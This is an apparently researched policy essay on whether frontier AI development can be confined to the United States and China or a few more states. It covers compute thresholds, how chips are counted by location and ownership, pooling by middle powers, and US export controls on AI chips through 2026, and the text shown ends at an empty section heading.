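# Confining advanced AI development to a few states, and the choice between bilateral and multilateral agreements

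## What it means to confine AI development to a few states

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given date. Confining its development means keeping work on systems above a stated threshold within a few states. The threshold can be set by the computing power used to train a system or by what the system can do. A government might want confinement because it fears weapons that AI could help design, a rival's military lead, or systems that people could no longer control. Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two is the obvious place to start.

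*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates how soon a third state could undo an agreement between the United States and China. If the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next closest developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. Both figures are rough, and they support the position of the paper's publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a global halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. An agreement between two states may be enough for most purposes if outsiders need fifteen years to catch up, but if they need about two, it provides only a short delay unless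 its members can also slow everyone outside it.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developers first collect text, code and images from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, it repeatedly predicts the next piece of the data, and software corrects the parameters after each error. This generally needs large amounts of data and compute (the processing power of the chips). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), that makes pre-training particularly sensitive to policies on access to either. Developers then fine-tune the model, and some of this work takes a great deal of human labour.

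*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that the specialised chips run thousands of calculations in parallel and outperform ordinary processors by several orders of magnitude on the matrix multiplications that make up most of a training run. A state that buys enough of these chips still needs skilled researchers to produce a frontier model, because training at this scale is a difficult engineering problem.

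The size of a training run is measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. It is the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed actually used, and the training time. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a common unit, has a rated speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed, a thousand H100s would take about 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months, to complete a run of this size. Ten thousand would take twelve days. A limit in FLOP therefore caps the total number of operations but not how quickly a developer performs them, so an outsider willing to train for longer needs a smaller data centre than the leaders have.

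Training an advanced model ties up many linked chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far fewer chips per copy, and the copies can sit in different buildings or on different continents. The trained model is a file of parameters, and whoever holds the file can run it without repeating the training. A state can therefore keep every large training run at home and still lose exclusive control of the resulting model, if someone steals the parameters or a company publishes them.

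An agreement can treat training models differently from using them. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, while letting people continue to use existing models. In practice, the same chips do both jobs, so inspectors would first have to find out which one a given data centre was doing.

### Four senses of where development takes place

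When people say that AI development is "in" a state, they may mean that the chips are located there, that the chips' owner has that state's nationality, that its government can give the developer orders, or that the chips were made there. A single project could involve four different states, one for each meaning.

Writers on computing use the word "sovereign" in different ways. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records two uses, one for capacity located in a country and one for capacity that is also owned there. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, examines how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the firms that sell the chips. Both schemes leave out the developer, which may own no chips and rent them abroad. This is a serious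 gap for an agreement, because a government that promises to stop large training runs is promising to control developers.

International law gives governments more than one route to that control. A state has jurisdiction over what happens on its soil under the territorial principle, and over its own citizens and companies wherever they act under the nationality principle. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, applied these principles to 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them by investment value. This is an initial estimate that uses investment as a proxy for computing power, includes projects that were only planned, and has no identified operator for 36% of the value. Even so, it shows that a data centre's location alone does not establish who controls it. Richardson and colleagues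 also distinguish claiming jurisdiction from having control. Several governments may claim jurisdiction over the same data centre, and which one prevails depends on its power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

A data centre in Glomfjord, Norway, shows how each of the four senses can give a different answer about where AI development happens. Nscale, a British cloud company, runs the data centre and used a loan to buy 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips for it. The customer for those chips was a Singapore company, Spring, which the Financial Times identified as a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Dina (2026) points out in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* that this link rests on the newspaper's reporting, because the company filings name Spring but never mention ByteDance. The newspaper also reported that the arrangement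 was legal, although ByteDance could not have bought the same chips in China. The table shows where development would have happened, in each sense, if ByteDance trained a model on those chips.

| Sense | State | What its government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Norway | Inspect the site, or forbid a use under Norwegian law |
| Ownership | United Kingdom | Order Nscale to keep records or refuse a customer |
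| Authority over the developer | China, through the parent company; Singapore, through the subsidiary | Tell the developer to stop, or to carry on |
| Manufacture | United States for the design; Taiwan for the fabrication | Withhold the next shipment, or attach conditions to it |

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has claimed more authority than the last row suggests. A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses technology exports, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to certain foreign companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers customers that are headquartered in listed countries, including China, or whose ultimate parent is. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting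 round export restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule applies worldwide. It can also apply to chips already in a foreign data centre if the operator starts to use them for such a customer, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes.

The US government now claims a say over British-owned chips in Norway because of where the technology came from and who is renting it. It is too early to know how much control this claim will give it. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* cites another Financial Times report that Tencent has agreed to lease about 6,000 newer Nvidia chips at an Nscale site in Indonesia, due for completion in early 2027.

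Frontier AI can look like a matter for two dozen governments or for one, depending on whether states are counted by where AI chips are located or by which country's companies own them. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a survey of public clouds that found AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had equipment for training. According to Epoch AI's data collection *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

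### Keeping the moving frontier and keeping a fixed capability

Confinement can have two aims. A group of states may want the most advanced systems at any given time to come only from its members. Or it may want to keep a fixed capability, such as the ability to design a dangerous pathogen, from other states permanently or for a set number of years. The second aim is much harder to achieve.

Chips deliver more computing per dollar over time, and researchers find methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of these gains, using terms from an earlier paper on training data, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. For example,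 training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the developer with the biggest budget moves ahead again. Big spenders therefore keep reaching new capabilities first, and each capability then spreads to those who spend less.

A few states can keep the most advanced AI to themselves by staying ahead of everyone else, which their larger budgets make much easier. But to keep a fixed level of capability to themselves, they have to stop everyone else from reaching it, and reaching it gets cheaper each year.

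In the simple model behind this argument, Pilz and colleagues assume that compute is a main determinant of what an AI system can do and, at first, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods. They then relax the second assumption. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret, which widens the gap. A leader that publishes its system's parameters closes the gap at once and cannot reverse the decision. Some tasks also have a performance ceiling, so others catch up when the leaders can no longer improve much. Programs that recognise handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so even a very large budget cannot produce much of a lead on that task.

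An agreement to stop gives the states that sign it a harder task, because they must keep outsiders below a fixed level of capability instead of just staying ahead of them. As long as the signatories train better models every year, an outsider who reaches last year's level is still behind. Once they stop, each gain in efficiency brings outsiders closer to catching up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own thresholds don't hold capability fixed, since a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP some years from now will be more capable than one trained with the same amount today, potentially much more. Their draft agreement therefore restricts research into better methods as well as the size of training runs.

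Which aim a government needs depends on what it fears. If it fears a rival's military or economic lead, staying ahead as the frontier moves may be enough, because the gap between the two is what matters. But reaching a capability first does little to remove the danger if it could kill large numbers of people in anyone's hands. Pilz and colleagues see some use in being first, because the leaders encounter dangerous capabilities before others do and can use that time to build defences, for instance by finding and repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They warn, however, that attack may be so much easier than defence in biotechnology that even a better model does not help.

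An AI capability can spread to more states even while compute remains concentrated in a few. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Those shares indicate who can carry out the largest training runs now, not who will be able to match today's models later. A given capability takes an absolute amount of compute, and that amount falls while the world's stock of chips grows, so a state that never holds more than 1% of the stock can in time reach a capability that was once far out of its reach. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later a company called Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. However, even if dozens of countries can reproduce an old model, it does not follow that any of them can build the next one.

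### The forms of agreement and the order of the judgement

A bilateral agreement has two parties, here usually the United States and China. These two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. Two governments can settle the terms between themselves, and the agreement covers the developers currently in the lead. It does not bind other states.

A supplier group consists of the states that make AI chips or the inputs to them, and its members agree on whom to supply. Members need not lead in AI, but Taiwan and South Korea matter because companies such as TSMC and Samsung fabricate most of the chips. The group can restrict outsiders without their consent by refusing to sell to them.

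Any state can join a global treaty, and those that do accept the limits themselves, usually in return for some benefit. These forms can also be combined. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China form the first executive council, other states join over time, and export controls keep chips from states that don't join.

Choosing among these forms comes fairly late in the judgement, which runs in this order:

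1. Define what the agreement is to confine: which capability or how much training compute, and whether the aim is to keep the moving frontier or a fixed capability.
2. Count the states that can do it now, and say whether the count goes by location, ownership, authority or manufacture.
3. Test how long chips, finished models and know-how can be kept from the others. The answer is a number of years, with a wide margin.
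4. Choose the parties. They have to include any state that could cross the line within the life of the agreement and that the members could not otherwise stop.
5. Work out how the parties would verify compliance, and what they would do about a member that cheats or an outsider that goes ahead.

Negotiators need to decide what a limit on advanced AI development is for before they choose the parties, even though the two largest are obvious. The purpose determines how long the limit must last, and two states that could maintain it for two years may be unable to maintain it for ten. If inspectors turn out to have no way of checking the limit, negotiators have to go back and set a different one.

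## Counting the states that can develop frontier AI now

How many states can develop frontier AI depends mostly on the threshold an agreement sets for the size of training runs. If the threshold is ten times the size of the largest known runs of 2025, the United States has plenty of chips to reach it, but China would have to use more than half of its chips. If the threshold is the size of the 2025 runs, both countries can reach it, and a few other states may have enough chips on their soil. Scher and colleagues propose a much lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which two dozen or more states could probably reach.

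### Counting by location and by owner

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates where AI chips end up by combining customs records with data on domestic production, because customs records miss the chips that China makes and keeps. In October 2026, it used this method to estimate the shares at 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. The American share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's yearly figures, puts it at 60% to 63% of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

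Customs records weren't designed for this purpose, and they list the product that crosses the border but not what is inside it. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) gives the example of an iPhone, which counts as a phone despite all the chips it contains. Similarly, an AI chip usually crosses a border inside a server. Most countries' trade figures also use broad six-digit product codes, which mix AI equipment with other goods such as personal laptops (Federal Reserve, 2026). US records use finer codes. *Trade in AI-Related Products*, a working paper that used a language model to sort them, found that Mexico and Taiwan account for about half of US trade in AI-related products.

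Two governments can also record the same trade differently. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets this gap as a sign of smuggling. An estimate based only on Malaysia's figures would count most of those servers as still in Malaysia.

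To count chips by owner, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates sales mainly from the revenue that Nvidia and its competitors report, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents based on peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI reports that the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

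The two American figures, 72% and 71%, are close only by coincidence. The 72% covers all chips on American soil, whoever owns them. The 71% covers chips that five American companies own anywhere in the world. It leaves out all other American owners, including Elon Musk's xAI, which had about 3% of the world's compute at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the ownership data because they rent most of their chips, and Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company. A count by owner therefore shows which companies could cut off a developer's access to chips.

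The same split appears in the rest of the supply chain. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, while production on Swiss soil accounts for one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while production in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a company's headquarters nor production on a country's soil is enough to establish government control.

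China's share varies even more with the method. The *Compute Forecast* for Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's ownership data and puts China's share at about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts, because Chinese chips need more power to do the same work. The ownership data leave out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added the chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries and reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, an estimate given with confidence only to within an order of magnitude. An agreement that binds developers needs a count that includes these remotely used chips, because the Chinese government still has authority over a Chinese company that rents chips in Norway or Indonesia.

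### The compute for one frontier training run

Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips came to 660,000 H100-equivalents. If they made up 3% of the world's stock, the total at the end of 2025 was about 22 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the stock reached about 35 million by mid-2026 and will be near 57 million at the end of the year.

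A state with 1% of a stock of 20 million has 200,000 H100-equivalents. With the same useful speed per H100 as before, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, that allows:

200,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is slightly more than the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. So at the end of 2025, a state with 1% of the world's AI compute had enough for one of the largest training runs then known, if it could use every chip for the run for three months.

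The proviso matters because a country's chips rarely form a single cluster. They belong to different owners, sit in different buildings and already have customers. A developer also needs compute for experiments and failed attempts before a final run, so a state with exactly 200,000 H100-equivalents would have none left for this work. However, it could manage with fewer chips by training for longer.

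The table repeats the calculation for thresholds ten times higher and ten times lower, and adds the limit from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The shares are of the estimated mid-2026 stock of 35 million.

| Size of run | H100-equivalents for 90 days | Share of world stock | States with enough chips on their soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 million | 6% | United States; China, with more than half of its chips |
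| 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 200,000 | 0.6% | United States and China; a few others possible |
| 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 20,000 | 0.06% | Also Germany and probably India, on public machines alone; others likely |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 320 | 0.001% | Probably two dozen or more |

At the highest threshold, China's position is weaker than its total suggests. It has 3.5 million H100-equivalents (10% of 35 million), but they are spread over many sites. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

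The states in the 200,000 row are the hardest to identify. States other than the United States and China have about 18% of the world's compute, so at most eighteen of them could have 1% each. The real number is probably much lower, because a few states tend to host most of that compute. Europe 2031 estimates that Europe as a whole has roughly 5%, so at most five European states could have 1% each.

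An older list of known computing clusters gives similar results for the large democracies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) used it to estimate that the G7 countries other than the United States had a combined 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. The list is far from complete. It totals about 1.4 million, and a few months later The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total more than ten times as large. If the missing chips were distributed the same way, the six countries would average just under 1% of the world total each, and one or two of them could well exceed 1%.

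Some candidates look weaker than their economies would suggest. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports that Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI chip concentrations in operation as of June 2026. Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, Norway, India, Malaysia and the Gulf states remain possible. A negotiator who needs to name a definite third state should look up each of these in Epoch AI's import data and then find out who owns the chips.

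More states will also qualify for this row even if none narrows the gap with the leaders, because the world's stock of computing power is growing. A run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP took about 0.9% of that stock at the end of 2025 and 0.6% six months later, and if growth continues it will take about 0.35% at the end of 2026.

### Who trains models outside the United States and China

The usual example is Mistral, a French company. Abecassis and colleagues describe its performance as below the frontier but comparable to it, at lower cost. They want other states to develop frontier models, which gives them some reason to rate Mistral generously. Scher and colleagues allow a couple of years for the next closest developer to catch up, which is consistent with that description, but a negotiator couldn't work out from either judgement exactly how far behind Mistral is today.

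South Korea produced five "notable" models in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States and 30 from China, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*. A notable model need not be near the frontier, so the five models show that South Korea has active developers, but not that it can develop frontier AI.

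EKA-1, a model that the Indian government presented in 2026, gives a rough measure of India's gap in compute. Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* reports that it has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. At six operations per parameter for each token, a common rule of thumb, training took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the model uses all its parameters for every token. That is less than a third of the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 and about 1/400 of the estimate for Grok 4. The run would still have exceeded the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, so by their threshold India already belongs on the list of states that can develop frontier AI.

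More chips alone won't close that gap. India's public programme had brought in more than 45,000 AI chips by June 2026. If they averaged only half the performance of an H100 and worked as one system, they could complete a training run about fifty times larger than EKA-1's in 90 days. But Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published in October 2026, finds that India is building AI compute faster than it can use it, and that much of the domestic capacity is idle despite subsidised prices. Developers can also train models without chips in their own country. Another Indian company, ZenteiQ, trained its two small models on chips rented from Google's cloud.

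### Operating and announced capacity in Europe and the Gulf

Europe's largest public machine for AI, Jupiter in Germany, has 24,000 chips and is already running. If each chip is equivalent to about one H100, Jupiter would need about 20 months for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Private data centres add much more computing power, most of it in the Nordic countries, and Europe 2031 expects the continent to have about 2 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. But according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the campus Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana.

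Europe's plans are much larger. Europe 2031 counts almost 21 gigawatts by 2031 across known and announced sites, 37% of it in France. Its default forecast assumes that developers will build most of what they have announced. Even then, Europe would have only slightly more than 5% of the world's compute, because the rest of the world is building too.

The large figures for the Gulf are also for planned sites. The table shows some of the largest planned sites in the two regions, as listed by Epoch AI, which describes several of the dates and sizes as rough guesses.

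| Planned site | Size | Planned date | Owner, builder or user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus, full size | 5 GW | 2030 | G42, an Emirati company, with US companies |
| Stargate UAE, within that campus | 1 GW | 2029 | OpenAI's Stargate project |
| DataVolt at Neom, Saudi Arabia | 1.5 GW | 2031, with 300 MW in 2028 | DataVolt |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 500 MW | 2030 | Humain |
| Fluidstack campus, France | 1 GW | 2028 | Mistral as a user |

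A planned site should count only when there is evidence of installed chips, and then only for the part that is running. Humain's initial phase of 18,000 new Nvidia chips, each worth roughly 2.5 H100s, would put Saudi Arabia above the threshold of 20,000 H100s but well below the 200,000 needed for a run like Grok 4. The American government has to approve the purchases. There is some reason to take the Emirati plans seriously, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues place the United Arab Emirates beside the United States at the top of their ranking of countries for building data centres, largely because major projects move fast in the Emirates. They also estimate that an 18-month delay caused by war in the Middle East would drop the Emirates to fourth.

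Counting planned computing clusters as working ones can produce absurd totals. *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, credits ten leading countries with computing power equal to 79 million H100s, more than three times the world's stock at the end of 2025. The article used Epoch AI's data and may have added up every cluster listed there without checking its status. The list includes the second phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, planned for 2030, and a rumoured Meta campus marked as unlikely, each very roughly estimated at 20 million H100-equivalents.

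Counting data centres is no better a guide to which states can develop frontier AI, because it would rank China below Germany and the United Kingdom. According to AI Index figures in La Nación, Germany has 529 data centres, the United Kingdom 523 and China 449.

Another mistake is to credit a foreign-owned data centre to its host as if the host could use it freely. If the Abu Dhabi campus reaches its full size, a count by location will make the United Arab Emirates look like a frontier developer, though American companies will help run the site and may use most of its chips. The Emirati government could inspect the campus or shut it down. To train its own model there, it would need the operators' consent or have to seize the machines. Running seized machines without the owners' engineers or new supplies from abroad would be difficult for a host with few developers of its own.

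### Whether other states could pool enough compute

States in this middle group could work together. In a blueprint published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that have significant talent, data and chips but are too small to sustain frontier development on their own. If they are right that such a group could reach the frontier together, an agreement between two states would not be enough to confine frontier AI.

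The case for pooling is that countries can share the cost of training a model, which stays the same however many people use it. Ten countries that each train their own model pay that cost ten times, while a partnership pays it once. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so each country would still pay roughly for what it uses. The memo projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. One middle-sized country would struggle to spend this much year after year, but a group might manage.

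Judging by chip counts, a single frontier training run looks feasible. The 79,000 H100-equivalents listed for the six G7 countries in 2025 could have finished a run the size of Grok 4 in about six months, if their owners had linked them all and used them for nothing else. The European Union also plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each, by 2027 according to the memo. If these are current Nvidia chips, they would equal about 1.25 million H100s and could perform nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, about eight times the estimate for Grok 4.

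Keeping up with the frontier would be much harder. The memo projects that the leading training run of 2027 will cost almost six times as much as the leading run of 2025, and better chips will provide more computing power per dollar. The five gigafactories together would then roughly match a single leading developer, provided they open on time and all work on the same model. The memo's cost estimates may also be too low. It projects a cost of $1.15 billion for 2026, but its notes mention that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs costing $5 to $10 billion by then. The European commitments behind the plan total just over €20 billion, which would buy about one leading cluster at the memo's 2028 price. Abecassis and colleagues concede that members would probably have to invest significantly more to keep pace.

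The plan also depends on linking data centres in different countries. The memo cites work by French and British institutions on federated learning, in which several centres train a shared model while each keeps its own data. That work shows that the method can work across a border, but a frontier run would require hundreds of thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. The memo acknowledges that chips concentrated in one place will keep some advantage.

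Excluding foreign-owned compute could shrink the pool further. Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to avoid such compute as far as possible because its owners could cut off access. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated nearly half of the data centre projects outside the United States, by investment value. A partnership that followed the memo's advice would therefore have to exclude much of the compute in its members' territory or buy replacements.

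Those replacements would also come largely from the United States. According to the memo's notes, access to enough computing power means, in practice, access to American-produced chips, and the memo's plans assume members can keep buying them. Bridge powers could probably afford to build a model that matches an earlier frontier, and with much more money and good coordination they might get close to the current one. But for now they would need the US government's permission to do either.

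## Whether chips can be kept from other states

American companies design the best AI chips, and firms in a few allied states make the parts and machines needed to produce them. This gives the United States a large say over who gets the chips. China is the only rival with a large chip industry of its own, and its leading designer, Huawei, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. So export controls can probably keep China behind the frontier until at least 2030. They can't stop it from repeating the largest training runs of 2025, because it already has enough chips for that. A state with no chip industry would probably need well over ten years to build one, but it could buy chips from China once China has some to spare.

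### From lithography machines to finished chips

A finished AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the data and deliver it fast enough to keep the logic die busy.

Production starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. ASML and two Japanese firms, Nikon and Canon, also sell older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. A factory can print finer patterns with these by exposing the same layer several times, but that slows production and raises costs. In a study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI expects China's efforts to build its own advanced lithography machines to succeed only after 2030.

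That date gives some idea of how long a newcomer would need. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* for keeping American and allied limits on chipmaking equipment. He traces the first of these limits to the first Trump administration, which ended in January 2021. So China, which has a large chip industry and a strong reason to hurry, will have spent about ten years or more on this one step. A state starting from nothing would probably take longer.

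In fabrication, a factory uses these machines to build the transistors. TSMC of Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips, and Samsung of South Korea also runs advanced factories. China's leading manufacturer is SMIC. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should be about 20% denser, but TSMC is improving too, so Epoch AI expects it to keep a roughly twofold lead through 2030.

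A designer can make up for low transistor density by using a larger die, but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work at the same defect rate per unit area. This is probably why Huawei made the logic dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, much smaller than those in its predecessor, the 910C.

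Three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Chinese HBM is two generations behind theirs. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, assigned about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose estimates Epoch AI uses, expects 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Until now, Chinese chip designers have relied largely on about 13 million stacks of foreign memory that they bought in late 2024, before American controls took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

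Packaging joins the logic and memory dies. TSMC leads here as well, but Chinese firms such as JCET have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. China can still import most of the tools for bonding one die directly on top of another, from suppliers such as EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands. In the last quarter of 2025, Chinese buyers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Huawei wants to use this technique to stack logic dies, which would fit more transistors into the same area without finer lithography. It plans to sell its first AI chip of this kind in 2030.

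The times in the table are rough judgements based on how long China has taken.

| Step | Leading firms | China's position | Time for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon and Canon (Japan) for older machines | Own advanced machines after 2030 | More than ten years |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC, at half of TSMC's transistor density | About ten years, if it can import the machines |
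| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) | CXMT and the smaller XMC, two generations behind | Five years or more for an existing memory maker |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan); tools from the Netherlands, Austria, Japan and the United States | Strong, but new to stacking large logic dies | A few years for a firm that already assembles chips |

A newcomer could work on all four steps at once, so the total time is closer to the longest of the four than to their sum. It could also skip a step for as long as someone abroad was willing to do it. The United States itself has no maker of advanced lithography machines and depends on Taiwan for most of its fabrication, so its controls work only while the other supplier states cooperate.

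### American controls from 2022 to the H200 sales

The US government first restricted individual Chinese companies, including Huawei in 2019, and began restricting the whole country in October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the October 2022 rule as covering advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and chipmaking equipment. McGuire explains that the rule barred China from buying any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020.

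A limit on performance encourages designers to build chips just under it, as Nvidia did. In October 2023, US officials tightened the limit to catch such chips. They also extended the controls to countries in the Middle East and to Chinese companies' operations abroad, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Nvidia then designed another compliant chip, the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) equates to about 220,000 H100s in arithmetic speed.

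In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips, and added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). The memory controls turned out to matter a great deal, since memory is now the main limit on Huawei's chip production.

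The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went furthest. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world and imposed quotas on individual countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that buyers in places that accepted certain security conditions could still have obtained large numbers of chips. The rule would have addressed a gap in controls on China alone, since chips can reach China through other countries.

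The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, objected that the rule covered a vast range of mainstream products regardless of how buyers meant to use them or how many chips they linked together. It also argued that the rule would undermine American leadership (SIA, 2025). The association's members stood to lose sales, but its complaint about breadth was fair, because a quota for each country would have restricted many buyers who posed no risk. In May 2025, days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Data centres then multiplied in countries such as Singapore, and Chinese companies rented chips there.

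American policy towards China itself also changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20. It eased the restriction in July, but then China restricted imports of the chip. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% fee. McGuire calculates that the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20 and nine times the maximum the existing controls allowed.

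Trump argued that H200 sales would keep American firms ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips (Newsmax, *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses*, 2025). BIS had presumed that it would refuse applications to export the H200 and similar chips to China, but in January 2026 it began reviewing them case by case, provided the buyers met certain security requirements (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

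Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China, and the US government approved 879,000, about a quarter. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* takes these figures from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which published them in November. Far fewer chips arrived. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, Nvidia had delivered no H200s by May, and a Commerce Department official told the committee in July that very few had shipped. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them. Most of the 879,000 therefore don't count towards China's supply, though the approvals show that the government was willing to allow their export.

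### The November 2026 rule and rented chips

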